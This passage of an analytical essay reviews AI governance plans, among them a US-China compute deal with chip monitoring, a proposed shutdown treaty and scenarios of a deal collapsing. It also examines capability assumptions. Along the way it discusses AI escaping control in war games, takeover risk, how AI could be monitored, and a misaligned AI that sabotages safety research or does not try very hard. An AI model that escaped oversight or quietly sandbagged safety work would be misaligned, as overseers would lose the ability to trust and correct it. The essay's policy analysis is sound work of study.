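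Kokotajlo thinks the first batch of equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. One useful kit would let an existing data centre serve customers but prevent it from training large models. The deal could start immediately without such kits if each country sent people to the other's data centres to touch the chips and confirm that they were cold. The drawback is that those chips would do no useful work during the 6 to 18 months that a crash programme would need to build better equipment.

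The plan also requires "total research transparency". Developers would publish their training methods and a live record of what their research computers are doing, but not their customers' conversations or the finished model weights. Kokotajlo pushed for this against co-authors who thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He worries that a company could do a month of forbidden work between an auditor's visits, or disguise the training of a dangerous AI as harmless safety research. Rival companies reading the public record would have the expertise to notice violations and a motive to complain.

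The last part of the plan covers what happens if the deal breaks down. Companies will have built many more chips by then, so a renewed race would go much faster than the one the deal interrupted. The plan would therefore let each country destroy the other's new chips, an arrangement known in the plan as *mutually assured compute destruction*. One method is a chip that stops working unless the rival keeps sending it a code. The other is to build American data centres in, for example, Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them with less risk of a world war. The plan includes both methods because some politicians distrust technical switches and others would never agree to build abroad.

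### What is advice and what is forecast?

Kokotajlo says to read the scenario's main recommendations as advice and everything else as a prediction of what would follow from them. A supplement lists which parts are which. Some details are still hard to classify. In the story, America pays foreigners a smaller dividend than its own citizens. The authors recommend a dividend with some foreign aid, but the ratio is their guess about what a real government would do, and they would prefer one more generous to foreigners.

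He also concedes that several of the recommendations are unlikely to be adopted. He doubts that America and China will make any major deal, or that companies will go much slower than they can. He thinks total research transparency is probably the least likely, but he still advocates it.

### Why not stop altogether?

Plan S, for shutdown, is the main rival among people who share the authors' fears. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a conference paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, contains a draft treaty for it. The treaty would halt progress before AI can automate AI research, for decades if necessary, while letting people keep using today's AI.

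The draft bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. The draft also forbids keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored sites. By rough arithmetic, 16 of these chips would take one to two weeks to reach the lower limit and two to four years to reach the upper one, depending on the precision of the calculations, so someone cheating with a small cluster could train minor models but would struggle to train a large one.

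Better methods could still make small training runs dangerous, so the treaty also bans some research. This is almost the reverse of Plan A, which makes companies publish research. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up America's lead, forgo useful AI and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

They favour a halt because nobody knows how to align superintelligence, so even a regulator with excellent information couldn't tell which project was safe. According to Mowshowitz, MIRI's leader Nate Soares makes a similar point about Plan A. He expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to reach wrong answers and press on. He still calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He doubts that it would work as written, but thinks the attempt might produce evidence that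 persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown (Plan S), which he sees as Plan A's main use.

Plan A rejects a shutdown mainly on the grounds that it wouldn't last. The history of arms control partly supports this. START and its successor limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the second treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. By Scott Alexander's count, the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. He argues that if a halt fails after ten years, the world is back where it started unless someone has used the time to make AI safer.

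The authors are similarly pessimistic about their own deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), reports that they give it about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding both is about 52% over ten years, 27% over twenty and 14% over thirty, so a plan that needs the deal to hold for thirty years would probably fail. Kokotajlo says he might switch to a shutdown if he became convinced that such deals could hold for decades.

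This is a good argument for using the time well, but a weaker one for continuing to build chips. If a shutdown failed after ten years, the world would have roughly as much computing power as before, whereas it would have far more if Plan A failed, unless the governments carried out their threat to destroy that computing power.

### Would either government sign?

Kokotajlo gives the US government three reasons to want a deal: AI might escape control, a race might start a world war, and a few executives or a president might use superintelligence to rule the country. He thinks any one of these should be enough. Still, he guesses that the US is the less likely of the two countries to want a deal, because a country that is ahead tends to think things are going fine.

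He says China probably believes that time is on its side and doesn't yet take loss of control seriously. Until that changes, it has little reason to sign an agreement. He expects China to change its mind if frightening incidents accumulate, or if it realises that America's advantage in chips will keep it behind until superintelligence arrives.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) doubts that China would want such a deal. It estimates the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else. A confident, rising country may not think it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, America would have more reason to want a deal, since the party that is falling behind always does. Even so, both countries have to want a deal at the same time. The best moment might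 be when neither knows who is winning, or when an accident has frightened both.

Agreeing on terms would also be difficult. Some critics Mowshowitz quotes think China might accept equality with America but would never agree to give up its chance to lead, while America would insist on staying ahead. He concedes there may be no terms both would accept, but thinks governments often find some when the gains from a deal are large enough.

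Plan A tries to give each side something. China gets America's methods, because all research becomes public, and America keeps more computing power than China, though its lead shrinks. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) puts America's share of the world's AI compute at 80% before the deal and China's at 8%. By 2040 the shares are 35% and 20%. An American negotiator would surely notice that America's advantage over China falls from ten to one to less than two to one. Tom Davidson, who wrote the critique, fears that this change could let China win a race if the deal broke down, and that the result might be a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises this risk.

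The deal also lacks a way to settle disputes. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it, which frightens American regulators but not Chinese ones. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a treaty is supposed to narrow what the parties can fight about. A government will want to know what steps come between a first complaint and a shutdown before it lets its main rival switch off much of its economy.

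Kokotajlo answers that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present, and that he would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone designed one. He compares it to the alliance between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when two governments that distrusted each other coordinated constantly with few formal rules. The comparison gives some reason to think enemies can cooperate in an emergency, but it doesn't address the objection that governments might refuse to sign in the first place.

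His team has run about 100 war games in which people play presidents, companies and AIs. The players fairly often agreed to shut AI down worldwide, but usually after an AI had already escaped. About ten games began with America and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. This is some evidence that the deal would help, but not that anyone would make it, because the organisers assumed the agreement at the start.

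### The chips nobody finds

If governments find 98.5% of the chips, a cheating government could have the other 1.5%. The team imagined a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam and worked out how much power it would need and how it would get smuggled chips. They calculated that it would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level. This is one reason for the plan's 2040 date. Another is that chips and methods keep improving, so AI that takes a city-sized data centre today may eventually need only a university's computers. Inspectors could not find every project then.

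Kokotajlo also argues, without relying on the estimate, that if a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years with its few chips, the big companies, with vastly more, could presumably get there in months if nobody restrained them. Anyone who thinks secret projects are too fast for a treaty to contain should therefore be even more alarmed by open ones. If progress instead depends heavily on compute, hidden projects are slow and a treaty has time to work.

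The argument shows that hidden projects are a poor reason to prefer a race. But they could still cause a treaty to fail, and Plan A helps them in one way, by letting them read everyone's published research. To counter this, Plan A lets the legal projects advance fast enough to stay ahead of the hidden projects, which a shutdown would prevent. *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) says that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

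Smuggling could also make the deal fail even if no one runs a secret project. If China's government doesn't know where all its chips are, it can't prove to America that it has declared them all, even if it wants to. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing America's export controls properly or repealing them.

### If the deal collapses

Davidson's main objection is that Plan A would create a *compute overhang*, a stock of unused computing power that would allow a sudden jump in capability once restrictions ended. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood.

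In the scenario, compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion would be about 25 times faster (5 × 5) with 2033 compute than with 2030 compute, and about 625 times faster with 2040 compute.

| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
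|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1x | 1x | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100x | 25x | about two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000x | 625x | about 14 hours |

The last row isn't meant literally, because it extends a rule of thumb far beyond anything people have observed. But even a much weaker effect would leave regulators little time to react. Companies would also have a list of published but forbidden methods, which any company willing to cheat could start using immediately.

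The agreement then depends entirely on the threat to destroy the chips, and Davidson sees three weaknesses in it. The other side might take days to detect a violation, by which time the explosion could be over. The side that cheats might defend its data centres or disable the switches. Davidson worries most that the other side might decide not to act.

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects an attack in return. Under a slowdown agreement, the same expectation would protect a country that cheats. If America broke the deal and China destroyed America's chips, America would destroy China's, so China has a reason to do nothing. To stop America from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy America's chip factories and robots, and would lose its own in return. By the mid-2030s, these would make up most of both economies. To fix this, Davidson suggests letting reliable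 AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, but that seems likely to lose the plan more supporters than it gains.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but people would have to recognise an AI emergency from the opinions of experts who often disagree. A government that depended less on chips than its rival might also destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage.

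Kokotajlo says the cost of destroying data centres is deliberately set high enough that nobody would do it over a tariff dispute, but low enough that a frightened government would still do it to avoid losing everything. He admits that a new American president might still decide that the alignment problem was nearly solved and race ahead, while other countries were worried but not enough to wreck their economies to stop it. He thinks even that world would be safer than the present one, because people would have had several more years to study AI.

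This is hard to reconcile with the team's own numbers. If 48% of deals fail and the overall chance of catastrophe is 15%, a failed deal leads to catastrophe at most about 31% of the time (15 ÷ 48), even assuming that deals that last carry no risk. Yet Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions, and a race after a deal collapsed could be faster. Part of the difference arises because the 48% includes damaged deals as well as collapsed ones. He may also be counting on the extra years of research, or on governments carrying out their threat.

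Davidson would start with the reverse of Plan A, banning new data centres and chip factories but letting AI improve slowly through better methods. If that deal failed, companies would need time to build the extra chips before they could use them. Governments could also switch to building chips later, whereas under Plan A they would have to tear down enormously valuable factories to change course.

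Kokotajlo would be very happy with this version but prefers his own. He argues that a country can't get rid of a method once it has been invented, as it could a chip. He also suspects that new kinds of AI cause more misalignment than larger versions of familiar ones. Safe methods may also be inefficient, and if a readable, well-understood AI needs ten times the computing power of an opaque one, a world with plenty of chips could still run it. Davidson accepts that this is a big advantage, and neither claims to be sure which version is safer.

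How much the overhang matters depends on how dangerous it would be to race without a deal. Davidson points out that if racing is 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster race after a failed deal can hardly make things worse. If the risk is 10%, and limited compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion anyway, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to prevent.

### Who controls the computers?

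Ramez Naam concluded that Plan A's restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the American constitution, which protect free speech and privacy. Mowshowitz quotes him as accepting that the authors mean to prevent authoritarian rule but calling their proposals "profoundly authoritarian".

Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) that chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections, much like American drug factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines. He guesses that chips would cost a few percent more. Phones and laptops would be exempt, since training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the phones and laptops in the world. If production of these devices roughly doubled, governments might have to tax them or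 require designs that can't train AI.

Alexander counts the ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a real loss of freedom. The plan would instead have research published, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. It forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban and leave out the open publication of research.

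His comparison with medicines works well for factories but less well for data centres, because in Plan A's world most business, politics and private thought passes through AI. The plan promises that some services will keep no record of what people ask. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives the worldwide limits, in H100-equivalents: 100,000 chips with full privacy protection, 100 million with partial protection and 100 billion with none. If companies built up to those limits, about a millionth of the computing power would have full protection. Kokotajlo responded that the plan would still work with far more privacy and without the ban on open weights. That is a significant concession, and it suggests that the limits should change.

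Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects more broadly that the inspections would catch countries that break the deal but wouldn't stop a government from abusing its own powers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) answers that the American president can already take over a company's production under the Defense Production Act or block its products with export controls. It adds that Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see what the president can see now.

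Openness does make it harder for a company or government to secretly train its AI to favour a political candidate, because that would be difficult to hide in a public record. But people can only use the information if they can still vote, sue or protest, and many people living under the Chinese government can't. Krier would prefer to muddle through by trial and error, with precautions for a few dangers such as biological weapons. The authors reply that their plan allows ten years of muddling through, compared with months in a race.

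### What if governments take the companies?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wondered why Plan A leaves the companies privately owned. If voters fear AI and dislike the people who run it, a candidate who promises to nationalise it can win more votes than one who promises a treaty. The legal powers to nationalise it exist, and America has done more drastic things, such as banning alcohol. The reader doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would let private owners keep it.

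The authors say they don't propose nationalisation and don't think it would be the best response, but this doesn't tell critics whether they expect it. If most of the scenario is a prediction, they need to explain why a frightened president would leave the companies alone. Their war games aren't reassuring, because power struggles between the president and the companies were common. In one of the Plan A games, the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader, even though the AI was aligned.

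A seizure wouldn't rule out a deal with China, and inspectors could visit a state-owned data centre as easily as a private one. But it would remove the rival companies that Plan A relies on to watch one another and keep regulators honest.

### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve Plan A before publication, criticized its framing in *Selective Optimism*. According to Mowshowitz, Ngo sees Plan A as an optimistic forecast in which readers struggle to tell what the authors want from what they included for realism. Kokotajlo says he feels a bit bad about the confusion and could have been clearer. He and his co-authors think it is partly unavoidable in a story, and that ordinary policy papers have a worse fault because their writers can avoid saying anything about the future.

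The Consortium shows why the distinction matters. It pauses at the right level, steers developers towards safer methods and keeps public models bad at AI research. Alexander said the scenario assumes wise decisions only from America, but the Consortium, a group of rival states, also repeatedly chooses well. The authors could reply that they don't take this for granted, and Kokotajlo names bad decisions by regulators as the most likely way for the plan to fail. In that case, the main story shows a lucky outcome, and a reader judging the policy has to look at the branches where things go wrong.

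Ngo also questioned whether a race with China would drive events, and expected domestic politics to matter more. Mowshowitz disagrees, because people in Washington talk about AI as a race and would dismiss a plan that didn't treat it as one. But Kokotajlo has come to agree with much of Ngo's view, and now thinks the scenario conceded too much by assuming that America can't regulate its companies until China does the same.

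### The deal comes too late

The plan's schedule now looks too late. In July, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his median forecast for the full automation of AI research was already the end of 2028, before the deal begins. In November, his group forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so a treaty signed in 2029 would come as much as two years after the event it was meant to control.

The group had started to change its advice before then. In July, Kokotajlo said that America should regulate at home first and then ask China to match its rules. In August, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for domestic regulation. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

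His main idea in July was to limit the computing power that leading companies use for research. They use perhaps half of it to develop new models. He would require them to use 80% for serving customers, leaving 20% for research and training. A government could check this without much expertise, because it would only need to know roughly what each data centre is doing. Customers would also benefit from lower prices. He guessed that the limit would slow progress by 25% to 50%.

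Suppose that in December 2026 a superhuman AI researcher is 12 months away at full speed. It would be 16 months away at three-quarters speed and 24 at half speed, so the rule would delay it from December 2027 to between April and December 2028. That is still too early for a 2029 treaty. But a crash programme for monitoring equipment takes 6 to 18 months, so one started in December 2026 would finish between June 2027 and June 2028. The equipment has a fair chance of being ready before the AI researcher if the rule is in force, and a much lower chance otherwise.

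The usual objection to America slowing down alone is that China would catch up. Kokotajlo thinks it would catch up only a little, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones, through published ideas, leaks and probably spying, that they would slow down too. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful, and estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a complete American pause. The two views are compatible, since Kokotajlo proposes only a slower pace for a limited time while the governments negotiate, not a complete pause.

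### The politics of 2026

American policy has already moved faster than most people expected. The Trump administration had opposed all AI regulation, but in 2026 it used export controls to halt the release of an Anthropic model, Claude Fable, over fears that people would misuse it for hacking and terrorism. It let the model return once Anthropic promised more safeguards. That January, it had also quietly required chipmakers to identify their customers and certify how securely they keep their chips. Alexander points out that these chip rules go a substantial part of the way toward those in Plan A, and that hardly anyone objected to them.

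The heads of the leading companies also made commitments on a slowdown in September. Kokotajlo says that some researchers at the companies are interested in a limit on the computing power used for research, and that many Americans want strict regulation whatever other countries do.

A slowdown faces plenty of resistance. Many critics don't believe superintelligence is coming soon, so they think no sacrifice is justified. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok argues that governments shouldn't greatly sacrifice property rights just to gain time, without a clear view of the danger and its solution. Chipmakers also have a great deal to lose. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to loosen export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying whole data centres would be far greater.

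The American measures restricted the country's own companies and gave China no power over American computers. The US government can impose such restrictions quickly and lift them just as quickly. Under Plan A, it would have to accept Chinese inspectors, publish its companies' methods and let China disable its newest chips. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that the domestic limits Kokotajlo now puts first are feasible, but weak evidence that the treaty is.

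Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has suggested that believers and sceptics agree in advance on triggers, such as a terrible pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and promise to take a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them occur. Sceptics could accept this because they expect the triggers never to occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since people have ignored many warning signs they once thought obvious. In Kokotajlo's war games, too, leaders tended to act only after an AI had escaped, so such triggers could easily come too late.

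## What do the roadmaps assume about AI capabilities?

Many disputes about slowing AI down come from disagreement about what AI will be able to do. In Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to Plan A, Vitalik Buterin writes that he would side with the plan's critics if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, and would be closer to the plan's position if he were confident that superintelligence will arrive in 2030. He is confident of neither. Anyone who writes a roadmap still has to assume an answer, but few writers state which one they assumed.

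Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explicitly states five assumptions: that developers will keep using today's broad methods, that AI won't stop improving at human level, that nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, that AI may speed up AI research, and that capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps. Other roadmaps depend on three more, which they mostly leave unstated: that frontier AI needs huge and visible computers, that AI will be useful for safety research before people lose control of it, and that better AI quickly makes its owner richer and more powerful.

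### The same methods, on an uncertain date

Google DeepMind defines the current methods broadly as training systems that learn and search, giving them ever more computing power and data, and looking for ways to use both more efficiently. In 2025 the company expected developers to keep using these methods until at least 2030, partly because no other approach looked nearly as promising. Compute for the largest training runs had also grown about fourfold a year, and a study the company relied on found that there would probably be enough electricity, chips and data for a run in 2030 with 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

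This assumption could fail in two ways. If the methods stop working before AI becomes dangerous, much of the safety research will be wasted, but the danger will also have shrunk. If a different method takes over, the danger remains and Google DeepMind would have to rethink its plan from the start. Hobbhahn's roadmap has the same weakness because it relies mainly on reading what an AI writes while it reasons. A new kind of AI that doesn't reason in words would remove that defence without reducing the danger.

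Google DeepMind assumes only that a wide range of dates for very capable AI is plausible, including some before 2030, which is hard to refute. It also recalls how badly earlier forecasters did. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. If very capable AI turned out to be decades away, the company's preference for safeguards that engineers can add quickly would have been a mistake.

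### Beyond human level

Google DeepMind looked for a principled reason why AI progress should stop at human level and found none. AI already beats every human at some tasks. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, while no human has ever exceeded 2882, a gap that implies the program would score almost 99% against the best player in history. Google DeepMind adds Go and the prediction of protein shapes as further examples. These systems are narrow, but AI was becoming more general.

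Later evidence supports the assumption that AI will not stop at human level. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years, and AI also answered an important open question in quantum cryptography. According to Asia Times, the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the disproof. This illustrates why Google DeepMind wants AI to help judge the work of other AI. If AI stopped at human level, experts could in principle supervise it themselves, though they would still struggle with its speed and scale.

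Critics often attack a stronger claim. Kevin Kelly, who writes The Technium, listed five assumptions that he thought had no evidence behind them, including the idea that intelligence can expand without limit. The journalist Timothy B. Lee responded to *AI 2040* by describing a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, don't. Mowshowitz disagrees with Lee and admits that he hasn't found an argument that persuades people who share Lee's view.

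Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives reasons for a doubt like Lee's. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk to machine-learning researchers, he pointed out that chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead, however intelligent the forecaster. He thinks a surprising number of tasks have a limit like this, and that people are already close to it. New medical treatments often need trials that last 10 to 15 years, which no amount of computation can replace. Where people are still far from the limit, he thinks what they have learned and the tools they have restrict them more than biology does, so better AI makes people more capable as well.

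Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander replied that evolution on the African savanna never selected for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are near the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they had never claimed biology sets the limit. They think being able to calculate more gives little advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess.

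Even if the critics are right about elections, the roadmaps don't depend on AI being omnipotent. An AI could predict elections no better than a good pollster and still be able to break into a company's computers. Google DeepMind notes that AI could achieve things people can't by automating what they can already do and running it much faster and on a larger scale. Physical limits are a reason to doubt some forecasts, such as Plan A's economy that doubles about every year, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a company could lose control of its own AI.

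### Diminishing returns

Ramez Naam thinks AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively through better software alone, because each gain is much harder to achieve than the last. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, he says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AI that might plausibly want to do harm.

The AI Futures Project's simulation already allows for this. Google DeepMind borrows a simple economic model to show when AI would get better at finding improvements quickly enough to compensate. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Then

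growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β),

where k is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The important number is r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, then take between three and nine years:

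| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 12.5% longer | 9 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | Just under 3 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. Naam's conclusion requires an r below 1. The estimate for computer chess, which has the best data, is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so r could still be slightly above 1. In four other areas of software the middle estimate was above 1, though not by a statistically significant amount. The model overestimates speed by leaving out the chips that experiments need, but underestimates it by leaving out growth in the supply of chips. Google DeepMind concluded only that explosive growth was plausible enough to prepare for.

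Other sceptics suggest even steeper diminishing returns. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, considers a machine whose rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Over time T, its intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than linearly. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, from Am I Stronger Yet?, argues more generally that every feedback loop eventually meets a limit, as smartphones did when their market filled up around 2015. That is surely true, but the limit for AI may be well above the level at which it becomes dangerous.

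Mowshowitz replies to Naam that the takeoffs in *AI 2027* and Plan A don't come from software alone. If AI also helps to build more chips, progress can speed up even if r is below 1. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but a single doubling of the pace is consistent with both views. A pace that kept rising after the easy gains were used up would be stronger evidence of a takeoff.

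If AI doesn't speed up research much, takeoff may last many years. In that case, a lead of a few months would matter little, developers could fix most problems as they appeared, and the emergency that Plan C is designed for would not happen.

### How much of research can AI do?

According to Shimabukuro (2026), Anthropic's AI writes more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its codebase, up from single digits before February 2025. But Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, fitting it into other systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI makes that third a hundred times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes

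1 / (2/3 + 1/300) ≈ 1.5 times as fast.

Under *Amdahl's law*, the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Anthropic's staff reported working 12 times as fast with AI, which is possible only if AI speeds up at least 92% of their work. A speedup that large therefore depends on whether AI can do the parts of research that aren't coding.

Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

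According to the logs, the agents suggested some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within a day and made no major change of direction afterwards. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, they added caveats instead of fixing it. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

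Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the Princeton team also acknowledges that it is known for doubting explosive progress, and says it recruited collaborators who disagreed. According to MIT Technology Review, the test used Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, which did well in early tests of research judgement. The test is therefore a poor guide to the most that AI could do by December 2026, though it is better evidence of which abilities come first.

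### Useful before dangerous

Nearly every technical roadmap depends on AI becoming good at safety research while people can still control it. Karnofsky's imaginary company and Plans A and C rely on this, as did OpenAI's Superalignment team. Google DeepMind supports the assumption by arguing that AI should at first speed up safety and capabilities research at similar rates, because the two share many tasks, such as running experiments and assembling data. The company doesn't predict that this will last.

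The Princeton results are consistent with the scenario Plan C has to guard against, in which AI becomes dangerous before its judgement is good enough for safety work. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, including making a model cheaper to run and breaking into a computer system. OpenAI saw early evidence of critical hacking abilities in its Astra model a month before it announced an AI research intern that still needs supervision.

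An AI that gives up on a research project after a day may also be too erratic to plan a takeover and hide it for months. Google DeepMind similarly says that severe harm depends on carrying out complex plans reliably. But a misaligned AI that can't escape could still sabotage the safety research it does, or not try very hard, and people might not notice.

If the order is wrong, a company following Plan C will begin its pause with AI that can't do the safety research the pause was meant for. People would have to do most of that research themselves, and a few months would be far too little time. That would favour a long halt over any plan that relies on AI's help.

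### Gradual progress

Google DeepMind gives two main reasons for expecting no sudden jumps in AI capabilities as long as compute and research effort grow smoothly. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working to improve, and average scores across many tests are fairly predictable. In one study, researchers could forecast these averages to within 20 percentage points for models trained with up to ten times the compute. Individual skills are less predictable, but the company found only a few cases in the literature in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. Both of the cases it describes followed an increase in compute of roughly tenfold or more.

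The company can tolerate an occasional moderate surprise in a single skill, because the model's other weaknesses would still limit what it could do. It is more worried that, after release, someone outside the company might find a better way to use an existing model, suddenly giving users everywhere abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

Google DeepMind does not assume that progress is smooth over time. Suppose a company tests its models every three months, and AI then makes research ten times as fast. Between one test and the next, the models would improve as much as they used to in 30 months, even though capabilities never jumped relative to the effort that went into them. It would make more sense to schedule tests by compute and research effort than by the calendar. Google DeepMind proposes having AI do much of the monitoring too, so that monitoring speeds up along with research.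 That works only if AI is already good at safety work and people can trust it.

A planned pause comes too late if capabilities jump past a company's stopping point between one model and the next. The evidence so far mostly favours gradual progress, but moderate jumps do happen, as when Claude Mythos Preview came in well above Anthropic's usual trend.

### Large, visible computers

Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty would both limit AI by limiting chips, which works only if building dangerous AI requires a great many chips. Google DeepMind similarly assumes that dangerous capabilities will appear in frontier models from a few developers. It acknowledges that several easily copied components could instead become dangerous in combination, in which case safeguards on any one of them would achieve nothing.

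Kapoor and Narayanan think this assumption is fragile. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they compare AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, and see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. The core techniques are well known, and they think rival states can match the best models within months. A single breakthrough that made training take far fewer resources could undo the controls.

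The speed at which rivals catch up shows that methods spread quickly, but not that chips don't matter, because the rivals use large data centres too. The fall in the compute needed for training, which is one reason for Plan A's 2040 date, is a more serious problem for a treaty that limits compute. Google DeepMind cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a model that needs 100 times the treaty's limit today could be trained within the limit in about four and a half years. Over the eleven years of Plan A's deal, the compute needed would fall roughly 90,000-fold.

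The best AI might still need the biggest computers by then, but a treaty has to keep everyone's AI below a fixed level of danger. The computing power needed to reach that level would probably fall more slowly under a treaty, since MIRI's draft bans some research and Plan A is designed to get most of its progress from larger training runs instead of better methods. If someone found a method that needed very little computing power, inspectors could count every chip in every data centre and still miss the project using it.

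### From capability to power

RAND describes five separate AI races, including those to develop AGI, gain military power from AI, and adopt AI throughout the economy. A country could win the race to develop AGI and do badly in the others. People who talk about an AI race usually assume that the winner will also be the richest and strongest country.

Narayanan and Kapoor based the main alternative to the roadmaps' view of the future on this gap. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, presents this alternative as the median outcome. They count even electricity as a "normal" technology, and they expect AI to bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but over decades.

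They divide the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people start to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to take advantage of them. The last stage is the slowest. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which didn't work. It took 40 years to learn that they had to rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line and change how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan thinks this stage has barely begun for AI, even in software.

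He also thinks the usual tests don't show how consistent an AI is. An AI that scores 70% might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A business can use the first AI for the tasks it does well, but it can't trust the second with anything important. Narayanan's group measured consistency along with other aspects of reliability, such as whether a model can detect its own mistakes. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

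Data on use and employment fit this account. O'Reilly reports that in 2025, nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using them on a given day. Those figures are too old to show current use, but they show how far use can lag behind access. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. He thought the overall economic picture was consistent with a normal technology.

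Noahpinion, an economics blog, gives two possible explanations for this modest effect. Regulation and other frictions may be holding AI back, in which case the economic effects should eventually catch up with the technology. Or, as the AI researcher François Chollet suggests, intelligence itself may have diminishing returns, so that a much smarter machine achieves only a little more and the economic effects may never catch up.

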